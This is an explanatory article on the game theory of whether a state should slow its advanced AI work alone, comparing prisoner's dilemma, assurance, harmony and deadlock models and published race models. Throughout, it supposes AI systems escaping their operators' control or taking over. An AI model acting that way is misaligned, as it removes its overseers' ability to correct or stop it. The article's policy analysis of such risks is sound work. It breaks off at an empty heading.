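# Unilateral caution when a state's own AI is the main loss-of-control danger

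## What the question is and the game theory it needs

In the debate over advanced artificial intelligence, unilateral caution means that one state slows or stops work on its most capable systems without a promise from its rival to do the same. Its purpose is to avoid loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The cause researchers discuss most is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind, and many focus on artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human performance at almost every mental task.

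*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the American government is about to build ASI. Its officials see a 10% chance that the system escapes their control and threatens human survival. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China builds ASI. They consider that a worst case whether the Chinese system escapes or works as intended and puts America at Beijing's mercy. A government that ranks its own survival above everything would therefore build ASI, because 10% is the smaller risk.

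Politicians have reasoned this way without the numbers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. A day later President Trump said that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. In The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), a scholar of international relations and technology disagreed with the president, arguing that an unregulated American industry threatens American security more than a surge in Chinese capability would.

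That last claim is close to the argument for unilateral caution. When the AI most likely to escape a state's control is the one it is building, rushing the project endangers the state, whatever its rival does. Holding back is then in the state's own interest, even without a treaty.

Whether this is right depends on three assumptions, each of which can be shown by changing the American case slightly. The first is about whose systems carry the risk. The comparison of 10% with 20% is valid only if an American ASI would remove the Chinese danger. If the Chinese project went ahead anyway and kept its 20% chance of disaster, building an American ASI would raise the total risk to 28% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), while holding back would leave it at 20%.

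Another assumption is how much a state gains by deploying first, or loses by coming second. The officials in the example consider Chinese dominance exactly as bad as extinction. By contrast, Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, preferred slavery under the Nazis to running the chance that the first test would burn up the atmosphere. Officials who thought Chinese dominance was a third as bad as extinction, and who expected China to keep control of its system, would treat the 20% as if it were about 7%, and hold back. The remaining assumption is what a state believes about its rival. If the officials had put the chance of a Chinese ASI at 5%, caution would have been the safer course even though they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction.

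Writers who fill in these assumptions differently reach different conclusions. Some conclude that a state should hold back whatever its rival does, some that competition will keep states from holding back unless they agree to, and some that each state will hold back if it trusts the other to.

### A game between two states

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the options open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values the outcome of each combination of options. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose once whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

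| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state most prefers to win alone (4), followed by both keeping a safe pace (3), both racing (1), and falling behind (0). If the game is played only once, only the order of these numbers matters, as Oye notes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), an essay on how states cooperate without a world government. Their sizes matter earlier, when a government works out what a gamble such as a 10% risk of catastrophe is worth to it.

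A state's best response is the option that gives it the highest payoff against a given choice by the other state. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is A's best response in both cases, which makes it A's dominant strategy, and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pair of choices where neither state can gain by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium in this table is for both states to race, which gives each of them 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

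This is the **prisoner's dilemma**, in which each side does best by racing, whatever the other does, though both would rather hold back together than race each other. The name comes from a story about two suspects who can each get a lighter sentence by informing on the other, so both inform, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet.

If officials in both capitals come to fear that a system they rushed would escape their control, the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2. A now prefers to hold back if B does (3 against 2), but still prefers to race if B races (1 against 0). Neither option is dominant, and there are two equilibria, joint restraint and a joint race. This is the **assurance game**, also known as the stag hunt or trust dilemma. In the hunting story that Oye retells, a group that surrounds a stag will eat well if everyone stays put, but a hunter who doubts that the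 others will stay will chase a passing rabbit.

Now suppose the payoff of a joint race also falls from 1 to −1, because officials think their own system would add to the danger even if the rival's were already deployed. A still does better by holding back if B holds back (3 against 2), and now also does better by holding back if B races (0 against −1). The same is true for B, so restraint is the dominant strategy for both states. This game is called **harmony**. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns 2018), a paper on managing shared resources, describes the same progression from prisoner's dilemma through stag hunt to a fully aligned game.

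In the harmony game, a rival's race still hurts a state that holds back. That state gets 0, well below the 3 it would get if both held back, and it holds back only because racing would leave it even worse off. The two states' payoffs can also differ. If A has the harmony payoffs and B has those of the prisoner's dilemma, A holds back and B races, so A gets 0 and B gets 4. The argument for unilateral caution is that A has still chosen well.

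Oye uses a slightly different test for harmony, which is whether a state prefers holding back alone to racing alone. In the harmony example above, holding back alone is worth 0 and racing alone is worth 2, so the example fails this test even though restraint is dominant. But a state cannot move between those two outcomes by itself, because its rival would have to switch too. A government's choice therefore depends on comparing its options with the rival's choice held fixed.

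The last game, **deadlock**, swaps the 3 and the 1 in the first table, so that both states prefer a joint race to joint restraint. Racing is dominant again, but neither state regrets the result. From outside, deadlock looks just like a prisoner's dilemma, and Oye relays the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that analysts who see conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties missed a bargain. Trump's remarks partly fit both games. The wish to stay ahead of China is the motive of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. But he also complained that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", and a government that believes this has little reason to want a joint pause.

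| Game | Both hold back | Only A races | Only A holds back | Both race | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Races either way |
| Assurance game | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Does what it expects B to do |
| Harmony | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Holds back either way |
| Deadlock | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | Races either way, and prefers a joint race |

A game's payoffs may not match the name its author gives it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalises the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times the rival's capability, where ψ is a rivalry coefficient greater than zero. If safety work slows capability growth, a state that does more of it loses security whatever the rival does, so racing is dominant. But when both states have the same capability *m*, each has security of (1 − ψ)*m*. If ψ is below 1, both become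 more secure when both race, so the formula describes a deadlock. It yields a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1 or if safety has a value of its own that the formula omits. The formula also leaves out the risk from a state's own AI.

Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, but their payoff table, read in the usual way with the row player's payoff first, gives a harmony game. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If they choose differently, one gets 2 and the other gets 0. The two equilibria in their text require the defector to get the 2, but the table gives it to the cooperator. Cooperating is then better whatever the other state does (10 against 0, 2 against 1). This is probably a layout error, but it shows that swapping two numbers turns a race that only trust can prevent into a game in which neither state has a reason to race.

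### Harmony, cooperation and the need for an agreement

International relations scholars use the word "harmony" in a related sense. Keohane (1984) defined it in *After Hegemony* as a situation in which actors who pursue their own interests, without regard for others, automatically help the others reach their goals. His example is the idealised free market. Oye's is a world in which every government thinks open trade is best for its own country, whatever its partners do. Such a world would have open trade without any trade treaties.

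Keohane defines cooperation as governments adjusting their policies to the actual or expected preferences of others through some process of coordination. It starts where harmony is missing, and if nobody tries to adjust, the result is discord. This covers more than treaties, since a government may shift its policy towards a rival's wishes without bargaining. Governments can also reach an understanding without putting it in writing. In November 2026, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported a statement by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement.

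With this distinction, the question of whether restraint needs an agreement has a definite answer for any set of payoffs. If A does better to hold back even when it knows that B will race whatever A does, its restraint needs no agreement. If A would hold back only when it expects B to do the same, it needs reassurance. That might come from inspections, B's visible conduct or an informal understanding, and a treaty without penalties could be enough. If A would race even when it knew B was holding back, B's promise is not enough, and an agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing a state that breaks it. In a deadlock, where both states prefer racing to mutual restraint, neither has a reason to sign an agreement.

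Keohane thought harmony was rare between states. Even friendly countries that could all gain from trade quarrel over it, because particular industries bear the costs of adjustment and press their governments for protection. The costs of AI restraint would likewise fall on particular companies, so a government could fail to show restraint even if the country as a whole had harmony payoffs.

### What holding back means, and who does it

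Restraint is any choice that lowers risk but sacrifices some speed, and it covers two quite different policies. A state can go slower and more safely, with longer testing, staged release or a delay while safety research catches up, or it can decline to build the system at all. In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing down. That November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for something closer to a halt. In a post that VOA reported, she urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

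A state that tests for longer keeps some chance of finishing first and some risk of disaster. If it halts instead, it gives up the prize and removes the danger from its own system, but not the danger from its rival's.

The formal models define restraint differently. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a study of when self-interest would lead states to a moratorium, governments choose between a complete pause and a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The paper allows only these two options on the grounds that governments decide this way in practice. For Katzke and Futerman, restraint also means not building ASI, but a state remains free to seek a general technological lead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats safety as a matter of degree, with competition pushing it down to the lowest workable level. Results for one kind of restraint may not hold for the other. For example,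 a government might refuse a halt that let its rival continue alone, yet welcome a six-month delay that cut a 15% risk to 5%. A model with only a pause and a race cannot represent that choice.

All of these models assume that the state making the choice is a government that can direct its companies. Katzke and Futerman have in mind states in control of AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories. For the United States this is an idealisation. At the end of September 2026, around a White House meeting with technology executives, Trump said that he would never stifle the technology and that there should be "tremendous self-regulation", according to Mint's *Trump's AI game plan*. A government that could restrain its companies but prefers not to has, in the game, chosen to race. A government that could not restrain them is hardly a player, and the game then has many more than two players,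 because each American company competes with the others as well as with Chinese ones. One company that paused alone might lose its place to a domestic competitor without slowing the country at all.

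## The case that a state should hold back whatever its rival does

The case for unilateral caution is easiest to see for a state that has no rival. If the state builds superintelligence, it has a probability p, the own-system risk, of losing control and suffering a catastrophe, whose disaster loss is D. Otherwise it gains W, the value of winning. Building is therefore worth (1 − p)W − pD on average. Not building is worth zero, so building is the better choice only if p is below W/(W + D).

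This break-even rule depends on how bad disaster would be compared with how good winning would be. If the two are equally large, the government should build at any risk below 50%. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives these examples in reply to a writer who thought deterrence could work only if the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". According to the post, the threshold is that high only for someone who thinks losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good.

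A reader of the post objected that winning might be at least as good as extinction is bad, because the winner could shape the whole future. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Jones gives a reason to doubt this, at least where the prize is wealth. Extra income matters less the more a person already has. Jones estimates that an average American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. With a standard degree of risk aversion (a coefficient of 2), an average American life today is then worth 6 units of wellbeing, death 0, and life with infinite wealth only 7. A government offered infinite wealth would be risking 6 units to gain 1, so the break-even rule limits the acceptable risk of extinction to 1/7, or about 14%. With a coefficient of 3, the limit is about 8%.

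In Jones's own calculation, society can run the AI for as long as it likes and then stop. He assumes that the AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use, a figure he made up for illustration. With a coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, and so has no ceiling, society should continue for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. But if the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start, even with logarithmic wellbeing. Jones finds that larger risks can be justified if the AI lengthens lives, because longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra income does.

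None of these figures includes the value of beating a rival, but they show why a state's own AI poses a different danger from an ordinary weapon. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, observes that a missile or warhead mainly damages the enemy and endangers its owner only if the enemy responds. An AI that escapes control endangers the state that built it whether or not anyone retaliates, so a state that races ahead is the first to find out whether its system can be controlled.

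Adding a rival complicates the break-even rule, because leaving the technology alone no longer guarantees that nothing happens. The rival may build it, and then the state that held back faces the rival's victory or the rival's accident. Restraint is justified whatever the rival does only if racing makes the outcome worse even when the rival builds the technology.

### A model with two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, examines when a state should hold back whatever its rival does. Two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. In the paper's model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing, and four quantities determine what they get.

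The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard in computing power, research and economic size, with 0 for parity. Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is near 0, the slightest lead guarantees victory, and a larger σ gives the laggard a better chance. The winner's advantage, V, runs from 0 to 1. It is W in the preprint, but V here to distinguish it from the value of winning. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − V, so with V = 1 the winner takes everything. The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states and is on the same scale, so C = 5 means disaster is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

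A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, meaning its system is certain to be safe if it finishes first. Racing lowers that level to 0.85, which leaves a 15% chance that the system escapes control if the state finishes first. Racing also makes a state faster, which helps it as much as a 0.15 increase in capability if its rival pauses.

When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). With σ = 0.1, that is 50% at parity, 73% with a gap Δ of 0.1 and 88% with a gap of 0.2. The appendix uses these probabilities to calculate how large C must be before each state prefers to pause. L is the probability that a state loses if both make the same choice.

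If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause once

C > (V / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

If the rival races, a state does better to pause once

C > (0.85V / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1

The preprint calls these the cooperation threshold and the unilateral break threshold. The unilateral threshold matters most for this argument, since above it a state holds back even if its rival does not.

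If two states are at parity (L = 0.5), with V = 1 and σ = 0.1, the cooperation threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6, and the unilateral threshold is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9. If C is below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

The cooperation threshold is surprisingly low. Under the one-state rule, a government facing a 15% risk would build unless disaster was at least 5.7 times as bad as winning was good. A government in this model gives up much less by pausing, since if its rival pauses too, it still has an even chance of winning, without any danger. The unilateral threshold is much higher, and even above it pausing can be only slightly better than racing. At C = 10, a state whose rival races can expect −1.04 if it pauses and −1.08 if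 it races.

### How a lead changes the result

A gap between the states makes their thresholds differ. The table gives the value of C above which each state pauses, still with V = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Capability gap | Frontrunner, if the laggard pauses | Frontrunner, if the laggard races | Laggard, if the frontrunner pauses | Laggard, if the frontrunner races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
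| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | always pauses | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If the gap is 0.1 and both governments put C at 5, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, because 5 is above both of its thresholds. The laggard would race if it expected the frontrunner to race, because 5 is below 13.4. But it can work out that the frontrunner will pause, and its threshold for pausing in that case is only 2.8, so it pauses too. A joint pause is therefore the only equilibrium. At parity, the same C would leave two equilibria, a joint pause and a joint race.

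Only the frontrunner holds back regardless of what its rival does, so this is not strictly harmony. The laggard holds back because it understands the frontrunner's position. Still, neither state needs a promise from the other, and a leading state that fears its own system enough can bring about joint restraint by acting in its own interest.

The preprint sorts all such cases into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, as they do with a gap of 0.1 and C = 5. In Preemption both race, as at parity with C = 1. In Trust, the assurance game, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, as at parity with C = 5. In Subversion the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, for example with a gap of 0.2 and C = 2. The frontrunner has still chosen well in that example, because it has a 62% chance of winning even if it pauses while the laggard races. But there is a 38% chance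 that the laggard, the less careful state, builds superintelligence first.

The laggard's thresholds rise with the gap because racing offers it a way to catch up. Another blog post, *Pause from behind*, reaches the opposite conclusion about laggards. It argues that a laggard with no chance of winning should stop racing and prove to the leader that it has stopped. A leader with nobody close behind can spend longer on safety, which makes it less likely to cause an accident that destroys the laggard too. The two results differ because in the preprint both states choose simultaneously, so the leader cannot respond to the laggard's pause, and the laggard always has some chance of winning. The argument in *Pause from behind* fails if a second-place system would still be valuable, or if the laggard thinks a victory by the leader would be worse than an AI takeover.

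Restraint by the leader could also change a rival's conduct. In the comments under *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe 2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader called Larks described three ways this might happen. The rival might gain such a large lead that it had more time for safety than anyone had before. It might feel less need to hurry and pause as well. Or it might slow down because it had relied on copying the leader's models and smuggling in the leader's chips. Carl Shulman, another commenter, partly agreed about copying but still expected the gap between the countries to narrow.

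### Why a pausing state can still win

The preprint's result depends on the fact that, in its model, a state that pauses can still finish first. At parity, with σ = 0.1, it has an 18% chance of beating a racing rival, and if it does, its system is certain to be safe. If C is large, this 18% chance of a safe outcome is worth more than the even chance of winning it would have by racing.

The pausing state's unilateral threshold depends heavily on its chance of winning. If uncertainty (σ) rises from 0.1 to 0.2, speed matters less, so that chance rises from 18% to 32% and the threshold falls from 8.9 to 2.2. Reducing the winner's advantage also lowers the threshold, but by less. With V = 0.7 and σ = 0.1, it is 5.9.

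The pausing state in the preprint's model is still developing superintelligence, slowly and with perfect safety, although the preprint calls this a moratorium. If pausing instead meant halting, the state would have no chance of finishing first. At parity with V = 1, a state that halted while its rival raced would get −0.15C, because the rival would certainly win and would lose control 15% of the time. A state that also raced would get 0.425 − 0.15C. Racing would therefore be better by 0.425 however large C was, because the state would face the same 15% risk of disaster either way.

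*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which states that pause do not build at all. In that model, holding back against a racing rival never benefits a state unless disaster is certain. Both models assume that only the first advanced AI can cause the catastrophe. When a reader asked about this, the post's author replied that if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause doom, harmony, where holding back is best whatever the rival does, would cover the whole upper range of risks. The preprint lists the same assumption as a limitation, noting that a state that lost the race might go on to build its own system.

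The strongest case for unilateral caution that these models support is therefore for slower and safer development by a state that has a good chance of finishing first anyway. The argument for a complete halt also depends on the state's own system adding to the danger after the rival has built one.

### How far to trust the 15%

The preprint bases its 15% on surveys of AI researchers. It reports that the median forecast for human extinction is around 5%, that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers see at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale, and that an earlier survey found a combined 31% chance of "bad" or "extremely bad" outcomes. The 15% figure lies within this range, but none of the surveys produced it. The 38% to 51% result implies that the typical researcher puts the risk at about 10% or lower. The forecasts also concern the arrival of superintelligence as a whole,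 while the model requires an estimate of the danger a state adds by racing when it could have paused. The preprint cautions that such surveys are seriously uncertain.

In the model, a higher risk from racing strengthens the case for holding back only if the rival is also holding back. The next table varies this risk, again at parity with V = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Risk if a racing state wins | Pausing state's chance of beating a racer | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
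|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 18% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

Doubling the risk from 15% to 30% makes a joint pause much easier to sustain, but it more than doubles the level of C at which a state would pause alone. This is because the risk figure represents both the chance that the racer's system escapes and the speed the racer gains by cutting corners. A more reckless rival is therefore faster, and a state that pauses against it has almost no chance of winning. If the risk doubled but the speed gained from racing stayed the same, the threshold for pausing alone would fall to 3.1. Whether greater danger favours unilateral caution thus depends on whether the danger comes from haste. If superintelligence is hard to control however slowly a state builds it, the assumption that a pausing state's system is perfectly safe also fails.

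### Whether governments are becoming more afraid

The preprint also claims that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, so the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than most people think. Much of its evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause, and that May the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks the following month. In May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

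American policy has since moved the other way. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In *Existential AI risk*, a commentary on later work by Jones, Chevalier (2025) notes that the president and Congress maintained spending on asteroid defence in their 2026 budgets but cut spending on AI risk. *The Selfish Moratorium* concedes that investment and political rhetoric suggest the major powers still see more to gain than to lose from racing.

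Public opinion offers the preprint more support. In 2023, a YouGov poll found 43% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity someday, and a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, though an AI model found these figures for the post. The two YouGov polls do not establish a trend, because the first measured concern and the second measured perceived likelihood.

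The evidence also fits the model poorly, because polls about whether AI will destroy humanity mostly measure how likely people think disaster is. The preprint holds that probability fixed at 15%, and C is how bad a disaster would be. If a government came to think disaster more likely because its rival was cutting more corners, it would find it easier to join a pause and harder to pause alone.

### The argument that developers already bear the risk

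Someone can accept that a state or company endangers itself by building dangerous AI and still conclude that nobody needs to slow down further. Matthew Barnett argued this in May 2025 in a comment on Sharpe's essay. Sharpe had described a coordination problem in which everyone might privately think racing without safety guarantees is madness, but nobody wants to urge caution while others push ahead. Barnett denied that this was a tragedy of the commons, where each user of a shared resource gains by overusing it because others bear most of the harm.

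Unlike a factory that pollutes a river and leaves the harm to people downstream, a company whose AI destroys the world also kills its own engineers and wipes out its investors. Barnett thought that the main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would likewise spread far beyond the first company to get there. On his argument, each developer therefore already weighs much of what society would want it to weigh. In his view, companies appear to race because they disagree about how likely disaster is and how much faster growth is worth. He later granted that a small lead can make the difference between enormous profits and bankruptcy, and that progress would be slower without competition. He still doubted that the best pace for society was meaningfully slower than the current one, and suggested checking whether AI companies were lobbying for a slowdown that would bind them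 all. Others in the discussion replied that each company counts only the risk it adds to what its competitors already impose.

Barnett's conclusion does not follow from his premise alone. If the benefits of superintelligence went to everyone, the winner's advantage V would be 0, and both states in the preprint's model would pause at any positive value of C. The two arguments differ on whether delay does harm. In the preprint's model, waiting does no harm because somebody always gets the whole prize eventually, whereas Barnett counts the lost income and the deaths from diseases that AI might have cured sooner.

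Jones, whose paper Barnett relied on, weighs these same gains against the risk but does not endorse the present pace. Jones's recommendations range from 40 years of rapid growth to stopping at once, depending on how much people value extra wealth and how large the yearly risk is. Barnett's conclusion is most plausible if AI would greatly extend human life, which is also the case in which Jones finds large risks acceptable.

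His premise is weaker for states than for companies. Suppose disaster is nine times as bad for each state as winning is good, and the winner gains only what the loser gives up. A state that ignores its rival's losses will build at any risk of disaster below 10%. But the two states together gain nothing when one defeats the other, so jointly they should accept no risk. The private and collective limits are the same only if the rival benefits from the victory as much as the winner does, and few officials in Washington or Beijing expect to benefit that much from the other's victory.

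Governments may also fail to count the harm to their own citizens. Chevalier tested this with asteroids, which could also destroy a country or the whole species. By her rough calculation, American spending on asteroid defence since 2015 makes sense only if an American life is worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark that Jones uses. She counted only American lives, so disregard for other countries cannot explain the gap. The public was not opposed either. In a 2023 Pew survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

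## The case that competition defeats caution unless states agree

Barnett argued that AI developers would die in a catastrophe they caused, so they already have good reason to be careful. Carl Shulman, who has studied AI races for more than a decade, replied that this leaves out what competitors do. A company that slows down still faces the danger from everyone else's AI. It removes only the danger it would have added itself, so it weighs only that added danger against everything it would gain by coming first.

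Suppose a company thinks disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. Under the break-even rule, it would build without competitors only if the risk were below 10%. But if its competitors already impose a 20% risk, and skipping some safety tests would raise the total to 22%, the company counts only the extra 2 points. Because it gives disaster nine times the weight, it skips the tests if doing so raises its chance of a safe win by more than 18 points. Its competitors now face a 22% risk and can make the same calculation to regain lost ground. After six such steps, the total is 32%, more than three times the risk any of them would have taken alone, and they may be no further ahead than at the start.

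Shulman thought that differences of opinion make this worse, because the developer least worried about disaster takes large risks unprompted and sets a high baseline of risk for the rest. Leaders also tend to believe that their competitors are at least as dangerous as they are, which makes their own contribution to the risk look small. The gains from being first can also be very large. A company whose models are months behind may lose money on every sale while its competitors earn margins of 50%. A state that leads gains power, including the power to coerce others.

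Shulman claimed that most company leaders who expect to build the most powerful systems would first take a year or two for safety work if they had no competition. He expects the American and Chinese governments to want the same once they see evidence of AI misbehaving, if their rivalry doesn't prevent it. He did not claim that companies or governments secretly want to stop AI. He thinks most of them expect the benefits to outweigh the harms, and he opposes a permanent ban himself, although he puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 10% or more.

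Barnett answered that most heads of large technology companies want ordinary profits and would not accept a much higher risk of extinction to control the world. He also pointed out that politics can slow AI down too much, since officials who impose export controls or regulations get the credit while the harm is spread across the whole world. As far as he knew, companies were not lobbying for a slowdown that would bind them all. Amodei's later call for the whole industry to slow down is the kind of evidence Barnett was asking for, though it came from only one company.

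Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, also doubts that everyone developing AI wishes they could slow down. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he strongly rejected the description of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, though he thinks humanity is taking far more risk than it should. If he is right, some developers are in what game theorists call a deadlock, and would not slow down even if a competitor promised to.

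Some company rules nevertheless use the increment argument. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* objects to such reasoning on moral grounds, arguing that if a laboratory has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic, the existence of an equally careless second laboratory does not make this acceptable. That is a good reply to someone who uses the increment argument as an excuse, but it does not show that competitors will behave differently. The example also changes the strategic problem, because the two laboratories' risks add up and each one's increment is almost the whole 1%.

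### Why a lead matters

Shulman applied the same reasoning to a pause by one country in his comments on Sharpe's essay. He wrote that the American and Chinese governments could both stop their own companies from building an AI that might overthrow them, but that with a foreign competitor they would need to be much more convinced of the danger before they acted. An American pause without an agreement would also shrink the country's lead, leaving less time for safety work when the most powerful systems arrive.

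He compared this with nuclear weapons. He supports agreements to reduce arsenals, but would not want NATO to destroy all its weapons at once and then face extortion from Russia and China. A country gives up much less by making small cuts as a gesture of good faith, because it can deter attack with a small arsenal. He thinks it would give up more by losing a lead in AI. His argument is partly about timing, since he advises the frontrunner to keep its lead now and use it for safety later. A frontrunner that held back at the last stage, with its lead intact, would be following his advice.

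Shulman had already co-written *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), an early formal model of the relationship between leads and safety in an AI race. It appeared as a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal version followed in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). No team can decline to build, so restraint means building more carefully.

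A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone. Only the winner's system matters, as in the previous section's models.

Each team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 does not mind who succeeds. For a team with e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is how the American officials in *The Manhattan Trap* saw a Chinese ASI.

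Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the frontrunner ahead by Δ. If the frontrunner chooses a safety level of s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, which is what overtaking is worth to it. Letting the frontrunner win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

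s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e

The frontrunner wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place, so Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

| Frontrunner's lead (Δ) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
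| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

The middle column shows Shulman's objection to an early pause. A pause that halved the frontrunner's lead from 0.4 to 0.2 would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 60%. If the lead disappeared, neither side would take any precautions, since with equal capabilities the slightest cut in safety wins the race. That is more pessimistic than the result in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where two equal states can both pause and neither has a reason to stop. In that model luck also affects who wins, so cutting safety improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

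With zero enmity, the frontrunner can take full precautions however small its lead, because a laggard that cares only whether the AI is safe gains nothing by overtaking with a less safe one. Each side does what the other wants without an agreement, as in Keohane's idea of harmony. In the report's formula for teams that know only their own capability, safety does not approach its maximum as enmity falls to zero. But even there, if enmity is exactly zero and every team takes full precautions, no team can do better by taking fewer, since all already have the best possible result.

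Two states can dislike each other and still have low enmity in this sense, because e depends on how a rival's victory compares with a disaster. Suppose the laggard's government values its own safe win at 1, a rival's win at 0 and a disaster at −9. On the report's scale, where a disaster is 0 and a safe win is 1, the rival's win is worth 0.9, so e is 0.1. A frontrunner with a lead of only 0.1 could then be completely safe.

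Armstrong and colleagues give both sides the same enmity, but in the calculation above only the laggard's matters, because the laggard decides whether to overtake. If the laggard has an enmity of 1 and the lead is 0.2, even a frontrunner that doesn't care about winning for its own sake has to accept an 80% risk of disaster, because if it were any more careful, a laggard taking no precautions would finish first. So how cautious a frontrunner can be depends on how much its rival fears a disaster, which the frontrunner may not be able to change on its own.

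The report's remedies require teams to act together. They could build trust, share technology, merge their projects or agree on common aims, and might then agree to take more precautions than competition would allow. Both sides gain from such a deal if enmity is moderate. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, competition is worth 0.4 to the frontrunner and 0.2 to the laggard, while complete safety would be worth 1 and 0.5. If enmity is 1, the laggard gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to sign an agreement that keeps it in second place.

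### More knowledge and more competitors

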